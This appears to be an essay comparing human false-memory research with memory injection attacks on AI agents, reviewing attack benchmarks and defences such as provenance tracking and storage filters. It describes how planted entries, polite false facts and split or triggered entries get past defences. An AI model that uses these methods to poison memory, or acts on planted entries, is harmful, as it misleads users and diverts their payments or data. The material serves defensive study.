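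The lower figures could also have resulted from the chosen rules, so Wade and colleagues asked more than 300 members of the public to read transcripts, all of which Shaw and Porter had classed as false memories. The readers rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the student was remembering. The average ratings in the two experiments were 66 and 52 for transcripts that the judges had also classed as memories, and 17 and 22 for those that the judges had reclassified as belief. The public's ratings thus largely agreed with the classifications made under the stricter rules.

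The British Psychological Society reports that the researchers Brown and Heathers found errors in some of the figures in Shaw and Porter's paper. Shaw attributed the errors to rounding and missing spreadsheet cells and issued a correction. The 70% rate was not affected. Wade and colleagues' objection would reduce it to 26–30%, though they stress that even this rate is a cause for concern about police interviews. A single interviewer conducted all of Shaw and Porter's sessions, and participants faced no consequences for admitting to the crime, so the study cannot provide a rate for real interrogations.

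### The dispute over how many people are susceptible

Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews have argued for a decade that researchers and expert witnesses overstate how often false memories can be implanted. In their review of the implantation studies, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (2016), they found that 47% of participants had some recollective experience of the false event but only 15% likely had a full memory.

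Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, replied that the true figure is higher and that no experiment of this kind can set an upper limit. The studies used a few short interviews with little pressure, and false memories become more common and more detailed with each interview. In a rejoinder, *False Memories and Free Speech*, Brewin and Andrews cited an early version of Scoboria's pooled analysis, in which the two strictest categories contained 11% and 9%. Those figures add up to 20%, not far from 15%, so the two sides were closer on the numbers than the tone of the exchange suggests. They disagreed mainly about whether a laboratory rate is any guide to a particular witness who has spent months in therapy.

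The argument resumed after the Irish replication because Murphy and colleagues had published their transcripts. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin reread the accounts of the 43 participants whom the coders had judged to have a false memory. They looked for six details from the false story: getting lost for a long time, crying, the large shop or mall, the elderly woman, the reunion and the participant's age. On average, the participants explicitly recalled fewer than two of them. 58% of those with a partial memory and 20% of those with a full memory did not recall getting lost at all.

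Andrews and Brewin also found that about half of the 43 described an experience that resembled the false story but differed from it, such as getting lost somewhere else. They suggest these people may have been remembering real events. The relatives had answered a question about shopping centres and department stores, so the screening could easily have missed a child who got lost on a beach. After accounting for both problems, they estimate the rate of false memories could be as low as 4%, or about five of the 123 participants.

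Two replies appeared in 2025. In *Still Lost in the Mall*, Wade, Loftus and other researchers argue that people always rebuild memories from fragments, so we should expect a false memory to contain pieces of real experience. In *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, Murphy and Greene object to counting details. According to Drouin and colleagues' summary, Murphy and Greene point out that no participant with a full memory mentioned their age, which people rarely do when telling a story, and that the method gives a minor detail the same weight as getting lost.

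These replies answer part of the criticism. People forget most details of real events too, so a short account may still come from a memory. But a participant who does not recall getting lost has no memory of the event itself. Removing only those people leaves about 22 of the 43, or 18% of the whole sample, which is close to the 14% who said that they remembered. Reaching 4% also requires assuming that participants who mentioned a similar experience were remembering that experience, and it is not possible to tell from the transcripts whether they were. *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, a press release from Andrews's university, Royal Holloway, states as fact that half of the group had really been lost before, which goes further than the evidence.

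Szojka (2025), in *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind*, also criticizes how researchers measure false memories and questions whether the results apply to real cases. Murphy and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot show whether a memory of getting lost is comparable to one of abuse, or whether a relative's story is comparable to a course of therapy. The research does establish that suggestion can lead some adults to report remembering events that never happened to them, and that many more will believe such an event happened without remembering it. In practice, the belief may matter just as much as a memory. Murphy and colleagues cite a study in which people who came to believe in an invented childhood experience with a food changed what they intended to eat, whether or not they also remembered it.

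### How a suggestion becomes a memory

Most of these researchers explain false memories with the source monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out in 1993. In their account, people judge where a memory came from by its qualities, rather than by retrieving a label that records its source. Memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds, places and times, while memories of imagined events tend to include more traces of the thinking that produced them. Most of these judgements are quick and automatic, but people sometimes also reason about the source, for example by asking whether the event fits with what else they know about their life. They can mistake something they heard or imagined for a real experience when it has the qualities they expect of one, or when they do not examine it closely enough.

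An experiment by Lindsay and Johnson (1989) supports this account. Participants saw a picture and then read a text with misleading details about it. When they only had to say whether an item had been in the picture, many accepted details from the text. When they had to say whether each item came from the picture, the text, both or neither, the misinformation effect disappeared. Participants could still remember the source of the details but did not use that memory in the simpler test.

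Ira Hyman and Erica Kleinknecht proposed that to form a false memory of a whole event, a person has to accept that the event is plausible, construct an image or story of it, and then mistake that construction for their own experience. Drouin and colleagues describe a later revision by Giuliana Mazzoni and colleagues, in which a person first finds the event plausible, then comes to believe that it probably happened, and finally mistakes their images of it for memories. This order would explain why so many people in the experiments believe the event happened but do not remember it, since they could reach the second step without reaching the third.

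The evidence is mixed on whether plausible events are easier to implant as false memories. Brewin and Andrews's review includes two small experiments by Kathy Pezdek and colleagues. In one, with 51 students, 22% formed a false memory of a religious event that was plausible for them, and 6% formed a false memory of one that was not. In the other, three of 20 participants remembered getting lost in a mall, and none remembered an invented enema. Shaw and Porter, however, obtained about as many false memories of crimes as of accidents and lost money. They cite work suggesting that an event only has to pass a fairly low threshold of plausibility, which personal details can help it reach.

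Imagining the event gives it some of the sensory detail of a real memory. Hyman and Joel Pentland told 65 students about a spilt punch bowl at a wedding, then asked some to imagine the scene and others just to think about it. By Brewin and Andrews's count, 36% of those who imagined it recalled something of it, compared with 12% of the others. This is better evidence for the effect of imagining than the increase over successive interviews, because the groups differed only in the instruction to imagine. In the Irish replication, recall of true events also rose, from 75% in the booklet to 87% in the second interview. Repeated questioning can make people more willing to report vague impressions as memories, whether the event was true or false, and this may explain some of the increase in false memories.

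People also have good reason to trust the source, since a parent usually knows more than their child about what happened when the child was five. Surrounding the false story with true ones makes it even more credible. But the experiments described here combine the parent's authority with repeated questions, imagination and social pressure, and Shaw and Porter note that their results don't show how much each tactic contributed. Repeating the procedure with the same false story from a relative in one group and from a stranger in another would help isolate the effect of the source.

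### When the message outlasts its source

People can also know at first that a source is unreliable and later stop taking this into account, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a persuasive message and learn that its author is not credible, for example because of a financial interest. This warning, called a discounting cue, initially keeps the message from having much influence. Some weeks later, the participants agree with the message more than they did right after reading it, although they have received no new arguments.

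The usual explanation is that the link between the message and the cue weakens faster than the memory of the message. People may still be able to name the source if someone asks, but it no longer comes to mind when they think about the subject.

For a long time researchers found the effect hard to reproduce. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) identified conditions under which it appears through a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Persuasion increased over time when both the arguments and the discounting cue had a strong initial impact. Weak arguments leave little to persuade people later, and a weak cue does not hold back agreement in the first place. The increase was also larger when participants were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned about the source after reading it rather than before. The order probably matters because people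 who already distrust the author read the arguments more critically.

The sleeper effect concerns attitudes rather than memories of events that never happened. It belongs with the other findings because memory of what a message said can become separated from memory of where it came from. People in the source monitoring experiments attribute information to the wrong source, whereas people showing the sleeper effect may not judge the source at all.

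### False fear in mice

In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created a false memory in mice without using suggestion. They altered the mice so that cells in the hippocampus, which both mice and people need to remember places and events, would start producing a light-sensitive protein if they were active during a chosen period. A drug in the mice's food prevented this until the researchers stopped giving it.

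A mouse first explored a box, A, where nothing unpleasant happened. The researchers labelled the cells that were active in one part of its hippocampus during this time, which made them sensitive to light. They then switched the labelling off and put the mouse in a different box, B. There they gave it mild electric shocks to the feet while shining light into its brain through a fibre. The light reactivated the cells from box A.

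When the mouse returned to box A, where it had never received a shock, it froze more than control animals did. Freezing is how mice show fear. The mouse did not freeze more than controls in a third, unfamiliar box, so the treatment had not just made it more fearful in general. When the researchers labelled cells in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus instead, the procedure did not create a false fear of box A.

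The researchers needed a real memory of box A and a real shock, which they linked by activating the cells during the shock. They did not need a plausible story, a trusted informant or a period of imagining. The mouse's behaviour shows that it had come to associate box A with the shock, but cannot show whether it had any experience of remembering a shock there. Psychologists can investigate this in people by asking whether they remember an event or only believe that it happened.

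## Remedies tested on agents and on people

A defence can keep an assistant from storing a planted entry, record where the entry came from, or check the entry before the assistant acts on it. If these defences fail, someone has to find the entry and delete it. Research groups tested defences at each of these points in 2026. Psychologists have tested remedies for false memories in people since the 1980s, and some of these remedies resemble those for agents.

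### Keeping the entry out

The simplest defence is an extra instruction to the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried four versions on their six models, each of which controlled its own memory:

- a simple instruction not to form memories from outside content,
- an optimised instruction, which a program had improved over many rounds,
- markers around outside content, with a reminder to save nothing from inside them, and
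- the markers and the simple instruction together.

They tested each version against their original attack and against an attack adapted to the defence. The table gives the share of false statements that the models stored, first for the original attack and then for the adapted one. Without a defence, the models stored between 64% and almost 100% of the false statements in the original attack.

| Model | Simple instruction | Optimised instruction | Markers | Markers and simple instruction |
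|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8%, 93.2% | 0%, 2.6% | 69.6%, 84.0% | 16.0%, 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6%, 90.4% | 1.2%, 15.2% | 4.6%, 4.8% | 1.8%, 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0%, 6.6% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6%, 98.8% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 4.8%, 3.2% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4%, 96.6% | 0.4%, 25.2% | 78.8%, 67.4% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

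The optimised instruction cut storage to zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it stayed there under the adapted attack. But the adapted attack raised storage on Kimi K2.6 from 6.2% to 64.6%. Pulipaka and colleagues report DeepSeek V4 Pro's storage rate under the adapted attack as 25.2% in their table and 21.8% in their text.

No version was best for every model. Markers nearly stopped the attack on Kimi K2.6 but did little for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Choosing the best version for each model would have kept storage below 4% on five of the six models, even against the more successful of the two attacks. That estimate is optimistic because it uses the same results to choose the best versions and to measure them, and because real attackers can keep adapting.

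Models given the simple or the optimised instruction still saved what users directly asked them to save. It is harder to handle useful information that comes from outside content. A user may want the assistant to remember a flight time from a booking email, for example, and a rule against saving anything from outside content would block that along with the attacks.

Another approach is to inspect the document before the assistant reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues' best scanner, which ran on the open model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating the attacker's text for removal. They also tested activation probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity while it processes a document. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random document with an attack higher than a random one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The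 best single-layer probes reached 0.93 to 0.99.

A probe trained on one model performed near chance on another, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54. After the researchers aligned the two models' internal representations, the AUROC rose to 0.74–0.85, close to the 0.77–0.88 of probes trained on the second model. Only a model's operator can use such a probe. Attacks are also rare among the documents people open, so even a good probe could raise more false alarms than true ones.

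### Rules for what may enter memory

Detectors that look for commands can miss attacks that don't contain any. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent emails and calendar invitations containing planted content to agents with five different memory systems. Some versions of their attack, GhostWriter, contained orders, and others contained politely worded false statements or requests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 mini to look for prompt injection, it detected 85% of the orders but only 6% of the polite versions. DataFilter, a model trained to detect such attacks, detected none of either kind.

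Their own defence, AM-Sentry, judges an entry by its type and origin as well as its wording. It has three settings for deciding what to store. In the middle one, a language model gives each candidate entry four scores from 0 to 1: usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, type $t$ and origin $o$. Ordinary software then calculates

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1 - o)$$

and stores the entry only if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$. An instruction has $t = 1$, and an untrusted email has $o = 0.2$. An instruction from such an email therefore has $V = 0.8$, and the software rejects it.

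The formula is much weaker against false facts. Contact information has $t = 0.1$, so a colleague's supposed new address from the same untrusted email has $V = 0.08$. If the model rates the address as essential ($u = 1$), $U$ is at least 0.6, and the software stores it however unreliable the sender. Torres et al. introduce GhostWriter with the example of a false address for a colleague. In their tests, the middle setting still admitted 70–84% of the polite attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

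The strictest setting applies a seven-point checklist, rejects any entry with a high potential for harm, and uses a second model to check for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first. It admitted an average of 15% of the attacks with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, so the defence depends heavily on the model that applies it.

### Entries that are harmless alone

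A filter that judges one entry at a time can miss an attack spread over several. The benchmark *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) gives the example of an attacker who mentions on separate occasions that a company has two environments for releasing software, that the new one is faster, and that the new one has a certain address. Each statement is plausible, but an agent that later retrieves all three may send the company's software to the attacker's address.

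Gao and colleagues argue that a filter that checks entries as they are written to memory can either admit such pieces, and the attack with them, or reject harmless information of the same sort. They make a similar argument about entries that stay inactive until a particular task comes up. They tested 1,227 cases on ten models with 12 defences. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's answer and how often it answered correctly without an attack.

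| Defence | One harmful entry | Harm spread over several entries | Harm on a trigger | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Several methods combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |
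| Standard perplexity filter | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |

The results for attacks split across several memory entries support the argument. The consistency check stopped about nine tenths of the otherwise successful attacks that used a single harmful entry, but only a little over half of those that used several. Favouring reliable sources at retrieval worked better against these split attacks, probably because they fail if any one entry is missing.

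The argument about triggers has weaker support. The judge model cut triggered attacks by about three quarters, the same proportion as for attacks with one harmful entry. Gao and colleagues' own example of a triggered entry is an instruction to send a hidden copy of each month-end report to an outside address, which a careful reader would object to immediately.

To check that spread-out attacks really depend on the combination, the researchers removed entries from the agent's context and measured how much its answer changed:

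$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change after removing entry $i$ alone, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change after removing both. If the harm occurs only when both entries are present, removing either one stops it and removing the other has no further effect, so all three changes are equal and $\Omega$ is positive. If one entry causes all the harm, $\Omega$ is zero. $\Omega$ averaged 0.176 for spread-out attacks. Removing all the planted pieces turned 88.9% of the harmful answers into correct ones.

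A bad filter can make agents less accurate on ordinary questions. With the perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, agents answered only 61.3% of these questions correctly. A version that Gao and colleagues adapted to the task restored accuracy to 93.2%, but three in ten attacks still worked.

### Recording where an entry came from

A digital signature lets software verify which component wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a hijacked plugin that can sign false entries because it has permission to write to memory. Memory injection does not require a hijacked component, because the assistant itself writes the planted entry and its signature is genuine.

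Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, add a record of what each entry was based on. Suppose an agent reads a web page, writes a summary and later turns the summary into a note about its user. The agent wrote the note, but its content goes back to the page. MemLineage gives every entry a level from 0, for trusted content such as the user's own words, to 3, for outside content. A new entry $c$ takes its level from the earlier entries $p$ that were in the context when the agent wrote it:

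$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p}\ \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

The weight $w(p,c)$ estimates how strongly $p$ influenced $c$. The bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The new entry therefore gets the worst level among the entries that strongly influenced it. If the web page has level 3 and strongly influenced the summary, the summary also has level 3, and so does the note.

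Before the agent sends an email, makes a payment or runs code, MemLineage checks the memory entries behind the action. It can refuse the action, ask the user, remove the suspect entries and let the agent try again, or replace a suspect detail with one from a trusted source. For example, the recipient of a payment may come from a trusted bill but not from a note from an outside document.

In scripted tests of three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. The attacks and the agent's behaviour were fixed in advance, so this result is better evidence that the rules work as designed than that they would perform well in use. Ouyang and Hou also ran small tests with live models. GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

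The weights are a weak point because MemLineage treats a new entry as trusted if the model that estimates influence gives every earlier entry a low score. Repeated summaries have the same effect. In one of Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, the weight starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each further summary. By the fifth summary it is about 0.22, so MemLineage would lose track of the outside source with a threshold of 0.3. Developers can avoid this by treating everything in the context as a full influence, but many harmless notes then count as untrusted.

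MemLineage is also designed not to restrict ordinary recall. A planted preference for Brand X could still affect a shopping list, and an invented illness could still affect medical advice, as long as the agent takes no action on the protected list.

The role-grounding error that Bu and colleagues found passes checks of this type because the authorised memory system itself records the preference under the wrong user, so there is no forgery for a signature check to detect. MemLineage should still mark the entry as coming from outside and could block a payment based on it, but it would not correct the entry. Content review did not help either. GPT-5.6 Luna classified these posts as harmless in all five subject areas, although it flagged every post that used the attack from *Hidden in Memory*.

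### Checking entries before use

A check at retrieval can compare a memory entry with the user's current request, which is not yet available when the entry is written. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen drops an entry that is irrelevant to the request, contradicts trusted information, makes an unverifiable claim from an untrusted source, or contains an instruction from someone the user has no reason to trust.

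Without a defence, GhostWriter's planted entries changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time on average. When the strictest storage setting and the screen were used together, the whole attack succeeded in fewer than 12% of cases on average with three of the models and in 20% with Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the screen blocked much of what the storage rules had let through.

The defence caused only a small loss of useful memories in the stronger models. Torres and colleagues tested this with questions and tasks about a simulated working week, including deadlines and contact details that changed. A score from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 in the affected configurations. Llama lost more because it rejected many legitimate memories. However, the test covered only five simulated days, and the attackers did not know about the defence. Given the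 results for Kimi K2.6, a defence tested only against attacks that were not adapted to it deserves limited confidence.

### Deleting a planted entry

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested in July whether agents can clean up their own memory. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. Once the planted content was in memory, they asked the agent to repair its memory, using the same general request in every case and without identifying the planted content. They then compared the memory store before and after.

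On average, the agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of cases, but they also kept all the ordinary memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. An agent that deletes too much will often delete the planted entry, so the 86.3% figure is weak evidence that agents can recognise planted entries.

The results varied widely. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, OpenClaw made a clean repair in 93.3% of cases and Hermes in 24.0%. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination, and the language model that judged the outcomes agreed with human annotators on about 91% of a sample. Those limits cannot explain a gap of almost 70 percentage points between the two agents.

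The clean-up began soon after the attack. By the time clean-up begins in normal use, the injected content may have spread to later entries, as *MemoryDojo* found, and the agent may still have access to the document it came from. MemLineage's record of influences could help find the later entries. When someone deletes an entry, MemLineage also adds a signed note of the deletion and the reason, so an attacker cannot erase the evidence without leaving a record.

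### Remedies tested on people

In Lindsay and Johnson's 1989 experiment, the misinformation effect disappeared once people had to name the source of each item, which suggests asking an agent to do the same. Bu and colleagues' labelling test showed that this works badly when the model has to judge from the text alone. A similar remedy does work when software recorded the source as each memory was written. AM-Sentry's screen and MemLineage both use such records, so they don't rely on the model to remember anything.

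Warnings also help people after they have received misinformation. Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay combined the results of 25 studies in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (2014). Participants witnessed an event, received misleading information about it, and learned before the final test that the information contained errors. On average, the warning reduced the misinformation effect to less than half its size.

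The stricter instructions that Pulipaka and colleagues tested warn the agent before it reads the document. The closer counterpart would be telling an agent weeks later that a certain page was malicious and to disregard what it learned there. None of the agent trials described here tested that. Software with a complete record of sources could also remove every entry based on the page, which nobody can do for a witness.

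Aileen Oeberst and colleagues (2021) reversed false memories of whole events in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*. They interviewed 52 people three times about two true childhood events and two invented ones, which their parents had supposedly reported. By the third interview, participants had false memories of 27% of the invented events when interviewers used little suggestion and 56% when they used a lot.

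A new interviewer then tried two techniques. One was to point out that a memory can come from an outside source, such as a family story or a photograph. The other was to explain that repeated interviews can create false memories. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, close to their levels in the first interview. A year later, after the researchers had revealed the deception, the rate was 5%. The techniques had much less effect on memories of the true events.

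The agents in *MemSecBench* removed a larger share of the planted content but often lost good memories too. The two studies' results can't be compared directly, because one is based on what people report and the other on what remains in the memory store. The interviewer only gave people reasons to doubt a memory, and those people could still reconsider. An agent that deletes a correct entry loses it unless someone kept a backup. Marking an entry as doubtful, as MemLineage can, is closer than deletion to what worked on people.

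### Asking the user to confirm

A user knows whether they prefer Brand X, so asking them to confirm a new entry could catch a false one that every automatic check accepts. The request would need to show the proposed entry and its source, such as a web page about soft drinks. The surrounding software, rather than the model, would also have to handle the answer, because Rehberger's attack on Gemini succeeded when the model treated an ordinary reply as permission to save. Agents that work on a schedule would have to hold the entry until the user returned.

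The trials described here do not show how many planted entries users would catch. In Ouyang and Hou's main tests, the system refused suspect actions outright, and AM-Sentry decides without consulting the user. People who see the same approval question many times a day may begin to approve it without reading. An attacker's entry would then appear to have the user's explicit consent.

How many questions a defense would need to ask the user depends on how it recovers after blocking an action. On six banking tasks, Ouyang and Hou compared two recovery methods for use after MemLineage blocked a payment. The first removed the suspect text and let the agent try again. The agent often repeated the mistake, and MemLineage refused an average of 5.17 actions per task. The second replaced the attacker's payment details with those from a trusted bill. The average fell to 0.33, and the agent completed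 five of the six tasks. The researchers took the trusted details from the benchmark's own answers, and a real system would need a reliable source, such as the bank's invoice records. If each refusal had been a question to the user, the first method would have asked about five questions per task and the second about one in every three tasks.

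## Where the comparison with human false memory holds and fails

The comparison between planted entries and false memories is sound on some points but misleading on others, so each claim based on it needs to be tested separately.

### What people and agents have in common

Human false memory and memory injection are most alike in the loss of the source. People can remember a claim without recalling that they read it in a misleading text, and an agent's note can keep a page's claim without mentioning the page. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering" in their study of background reading. An agent that searches the web to answer a question will probably give its user a reference to check. If the agent reads the same claim in the background and saves it, the claim can return later as something the agent seems to know. Zhang and colleagues expect users to trust it more for that reason,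 but did not test this on users.

Many of the systems lose a memory's source because nobody recorded it, whereas people lose it because of how their memory works. Missing records do not explain every error, however. In the experiments by Bu and colleagues, each post kept its publisher's name, but the memory systems still attributed another person's preference to their own user. The source monitoring framework describes a similar error in people, who can misjudge the evidence of where a memory came from.

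Plausible falsehoods are also more likely to be stored than strange ones, at least in the agent that recorded wrong names and numbers but left *Moby-Dick* out of its notes. Zou located the damage by having the agent answer each question in the evening, with that day's transcript available, and again the next morning from memory alone. Its accuracy fell overnight by 8 percentage points when the transcripts were intact and by 21 points when 40% of the messages contained plausible changes. Most of the harm therefore came from the nightly rewriting of the notes. Psychologists have no stored text that would let them locate the damage in a person. Their evidence that plausible events are easier to implant is mixed.

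Agents often give extra weight to text that appears to be their own record, as they did in the benchmark by Patlan and colleagues, though Huang and colleagues found mixed results on OpenClaw. People trust false memories to varying degrees, and participants in the Irish shopping-centre study found their false memories fainter than their true ones. But a planted entry such as "the user prefers Brand X" reads just like a genuine one such as "the user is vegetarian", unless the model added a warning when it saved the entry, as some of Leong's models did.

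Harm can appear long after exposure in both cases, but for different reasons. In the sleeper effect, a message gains influence because people stop connecting it with its discredited author. A planted entry usually has no effect until someone makes a suitable request. Time alone weakened planted entries in most of the *MemoryDojo* systems. A closer counterpart to the sleeper effect would be a note saved with a warning that a later rewrite removes, but none of the experiments described here tested for that.

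### Where the comparison weakens

In most of the experiments with documents and emails, the agent stored an entry because it was following instructions in hidden text. This is more like taking dictation than forming a memory. People in the implantation studies had to construct the event, usually by imagining it.

The best reply is that interviewers also give instructions, and that an agent can store a false claim without any order from the attacker. But the agents in the heartbeat experiment stored such claims only when their own user asked them to save something, and they did not have to invent a scene. The errors Bu and colleagues found are a better exception, because the memory systems produced the false statement themselves by misreading a post.

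False autobiographical memories are about the person who has them, whereas most planted entries are about the user. An assistant that wrongly records a user's debt of $47,000 is like a secretary with an error in a client's file. The entry arguably implies a false episode in the assistant's own past, in which somebody told it about the debt, but the attack works even if the entry doesn't describe that conversation. False records of an agent's own work are closer to false autobiographical memories, but researchers have less evidence of complete attacks that use them.

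An investigator can compare an agent's memory files from before and after an attack and delete the new entry, which no one can do with a person's memory. Incomplete summaries and later copies of the entry make this harder in practice, but more so for the user than for the company that runs the service, because the company can access the whole memory store.

The percentages from the two fields measure different things. The 35% in the Irish study is a share of people who each went through the procedure once, while the 87.5% in the WhisperBench experiments is a share of preselected false memories tried on one agent. Psychologists also refine their methods, but they cannot rehearse on a copy of a person, as an attacker can with an agent.

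In the heartbeat experiment, an agent's personality strongly affected how often a false post misled it, which is the closest thing agents have to individual differences. Zhang and colleagues point out that users choose these personality settings. People may prefer a cheerful or bold agent, and those two personalities were the easiest to mislead.

An agent that puts Brand X on a shopping list has acted on a note, but this does not show that it believes the note or has any experience of remembering. Nor does freezing in box A show that the mice had such beliefs or experiences. Psychologists can ask people whether they believe an event happened and whether they remember it, and many believe it without remembering it. An agent's answer would be weaker evidence, because most of the models that Ranjan and colleagues tested were poor at recognising their own words.

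Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, would say that a belief is whatever guides action in the right way, so a note in the agent's memory could be part of a belief. That may settle whether the agent has beliefs, but it leaves open whether the agent experiences anything. Attack success rates do not depend on either answer, because they measure the agent's actions.

### Two theories of remembering

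Philosophers disagree about what separates remembering from imagining, and their theories classify planted entries differently. *Remembering* (Martin and Deutscher, 1966) sets out the causal theory. On this view, a person remembers an event only if they experienced it and that experience helps cause what they now recall, in an appropriate way, through a trace that has lasted since. Someone who has completely forgotten a holiday and reads about it in an old letter is relearning it rather than remembering it.

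For the agent that summarised the drinks page, "experience" can only mean that the page's text passed through its context. In that limited sense the causal link is real, because the page led to the entry and the entry leads to the later answer. But the entry misstates its origin by recording an advertiser's claim as a fact about the user. A witness in a misinformation experiment makes a similar mistake when they report seeing a yield sign that they only read about.

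Attackers who write directly to the store create a different kind of error. The agents in AgentPoison had neither performed nor read about the tasks in the planted records, so the records did not come from their experience. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian describes a causalist account by Robins in which an apparent memory is a confabulation if it lacks an appropriate link to earlier experience. The mouse experiment is the closest laboratory case, but the match is imperfect because the mouse had explored box A and felt a real shock.

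MemoryGraft is a borderline case. The agent read the attacker's document, but code from the document then created the records. The causal chain from the reading to the records doesn't depend on anything the agent understood from the text. The hardest question for the causal theory here is whether such a chain is "appropriate".

Michaelian defends a rival view, the simulation theory, on which remembering is a form of imagining the past. On this view, remembering an event does not require a causal link to it, even when the person did experience it. According to *Is De Brigard a simulationist?*, the simulation theory also denies that memory and imagination differ in kind, and treats memory traces as constructive. In *Mental Time Travel*, Michaelian accepts that the theory has counterintuitive consequences and asks how memory can give knowledge of the past if remembering is just imagining.

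*Confabulating, misremembering, relearning* (Michaelian, 2016) replaces the causal link with reliability. It classifies memory errors by whether the representation is accurate, whether a reliable process produced it, and whether that process is internal to the person who remembers.

| Process | Accurate result | Inaccurate result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and internal | Remembering | Misremembering |
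| Unreliable and internal | Confabulation that happens to be true | False confabulation |
| Reliable but external | Relearning something true | Relearning something false |

How to classify the Brand X entry depends on how one describes the process that produced it. If the process is "taking notes on each session," it may be reliable, which would make the entry a case of misremembering. If it is "saving what web pages claim about the user," it is probably unreliable, which would make the entry a confabulation. And if the memory store counts as external to the agent, then an agent that reads the entry is relearning something false.

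Attackers make reliability harder to judge because they choose the input. A memory manager could be right about 99 of every 100 ordinary pages and wrong about every page an attacker has prepared, so its high average accuracy would not measure how well it resists attacks.

The two theories also suggest different defences. A causal theorist would want to know what each entry came from, which MemLineage records. A reliabilist would want to know how often each route into memory produces true entries, which is closer to AM-Sentry's reliability scores. It is safer to rely on the record of origin when an attacker can choose the input, though even a complete record cannot show whether an entry is true.

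### A note from a former self

An agent's memory file consists largely of notes that the agent wrote earlier and now reads. In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* (2015), Barnett concluded that human memory does not work this way. By his account, most philosophers who had written about both memory and testimony thought that it did.

Barnett's example is a detective who concludes from clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and later tells the chief of police without thinking of the clues. The detective's belief still rests on them, so it is justified only if they were good clues. The chief has never seen the clues, and his belief rests on his reasons for trusting the detective. Years later, the detective has forgotten the case and finds his conclusion in an old diary. Barnett argues that he is now in the chief's position, because all he has is a report from someone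 he has reason to trust or distrust.

Under what Barnett calls the diary model, people are always in that position, because recalling something only gives them evidence of what they used to think. He rejects this model for people, arguing that memory preserves a belief along with the reasons for it, even while the person is thinking about something else, whereas a diary gives its reader a new belief for a new reason.

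The diary model describes an agent much better than it describes a person. Between sessions, the language model has no view about this user's taste in drinks. It forms one each time the system puts the entry into its context, and its reason, if it has one, is the entry itself.

Barnett's argument about testimony then explains why a bare entry is so hard to judge. Suppose that Sherlock, who is reliable, tells someone $p$, and Clouseau, who is not, tells the same person $q$. The listener has no evidence that either man is more reliable than the other. Let $O$ stand for what the listener ought to do, $B$ for believing a claim and $W$ for withholding belief from it. Barnett starts from two premises:

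$$O(\neg Bq) \rightarrow O(Wq)$$

$$O\,\neg(Bp \wedge Wq)$$

If the listener ought not to believe Clouseau, the listener ought to withhold belief from what he said. But the listener also ought not to believe Sherlock while withholding belief from Clouseau, because nothing the listener knows favours one over the other. Since a person cannot have duties that conflict, it follows that

$$\neg\,[\,O(Bp) \wedge O(\neg Bq)\,]$$

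The listener cannot be obliged to believe Sherlock and also obliged not to believe Clouseau. Barnett extends this to someone who reads two conclusions in an old diary, one reached for good reasons and one for bad, without seeing the reasons.

The argument applies directly to a memory store that holds two entries with no recorded source, "the user is vegetarian", which the user said, and "the user prefers Brand X", which came from the web page. An agent that sees only these sentences has no reason to accept one and doubt the other. A more intelligent model would have the same problem unless it had other evidence about the user. Recording the source of each entry would give the agent a reason to treat them differently.

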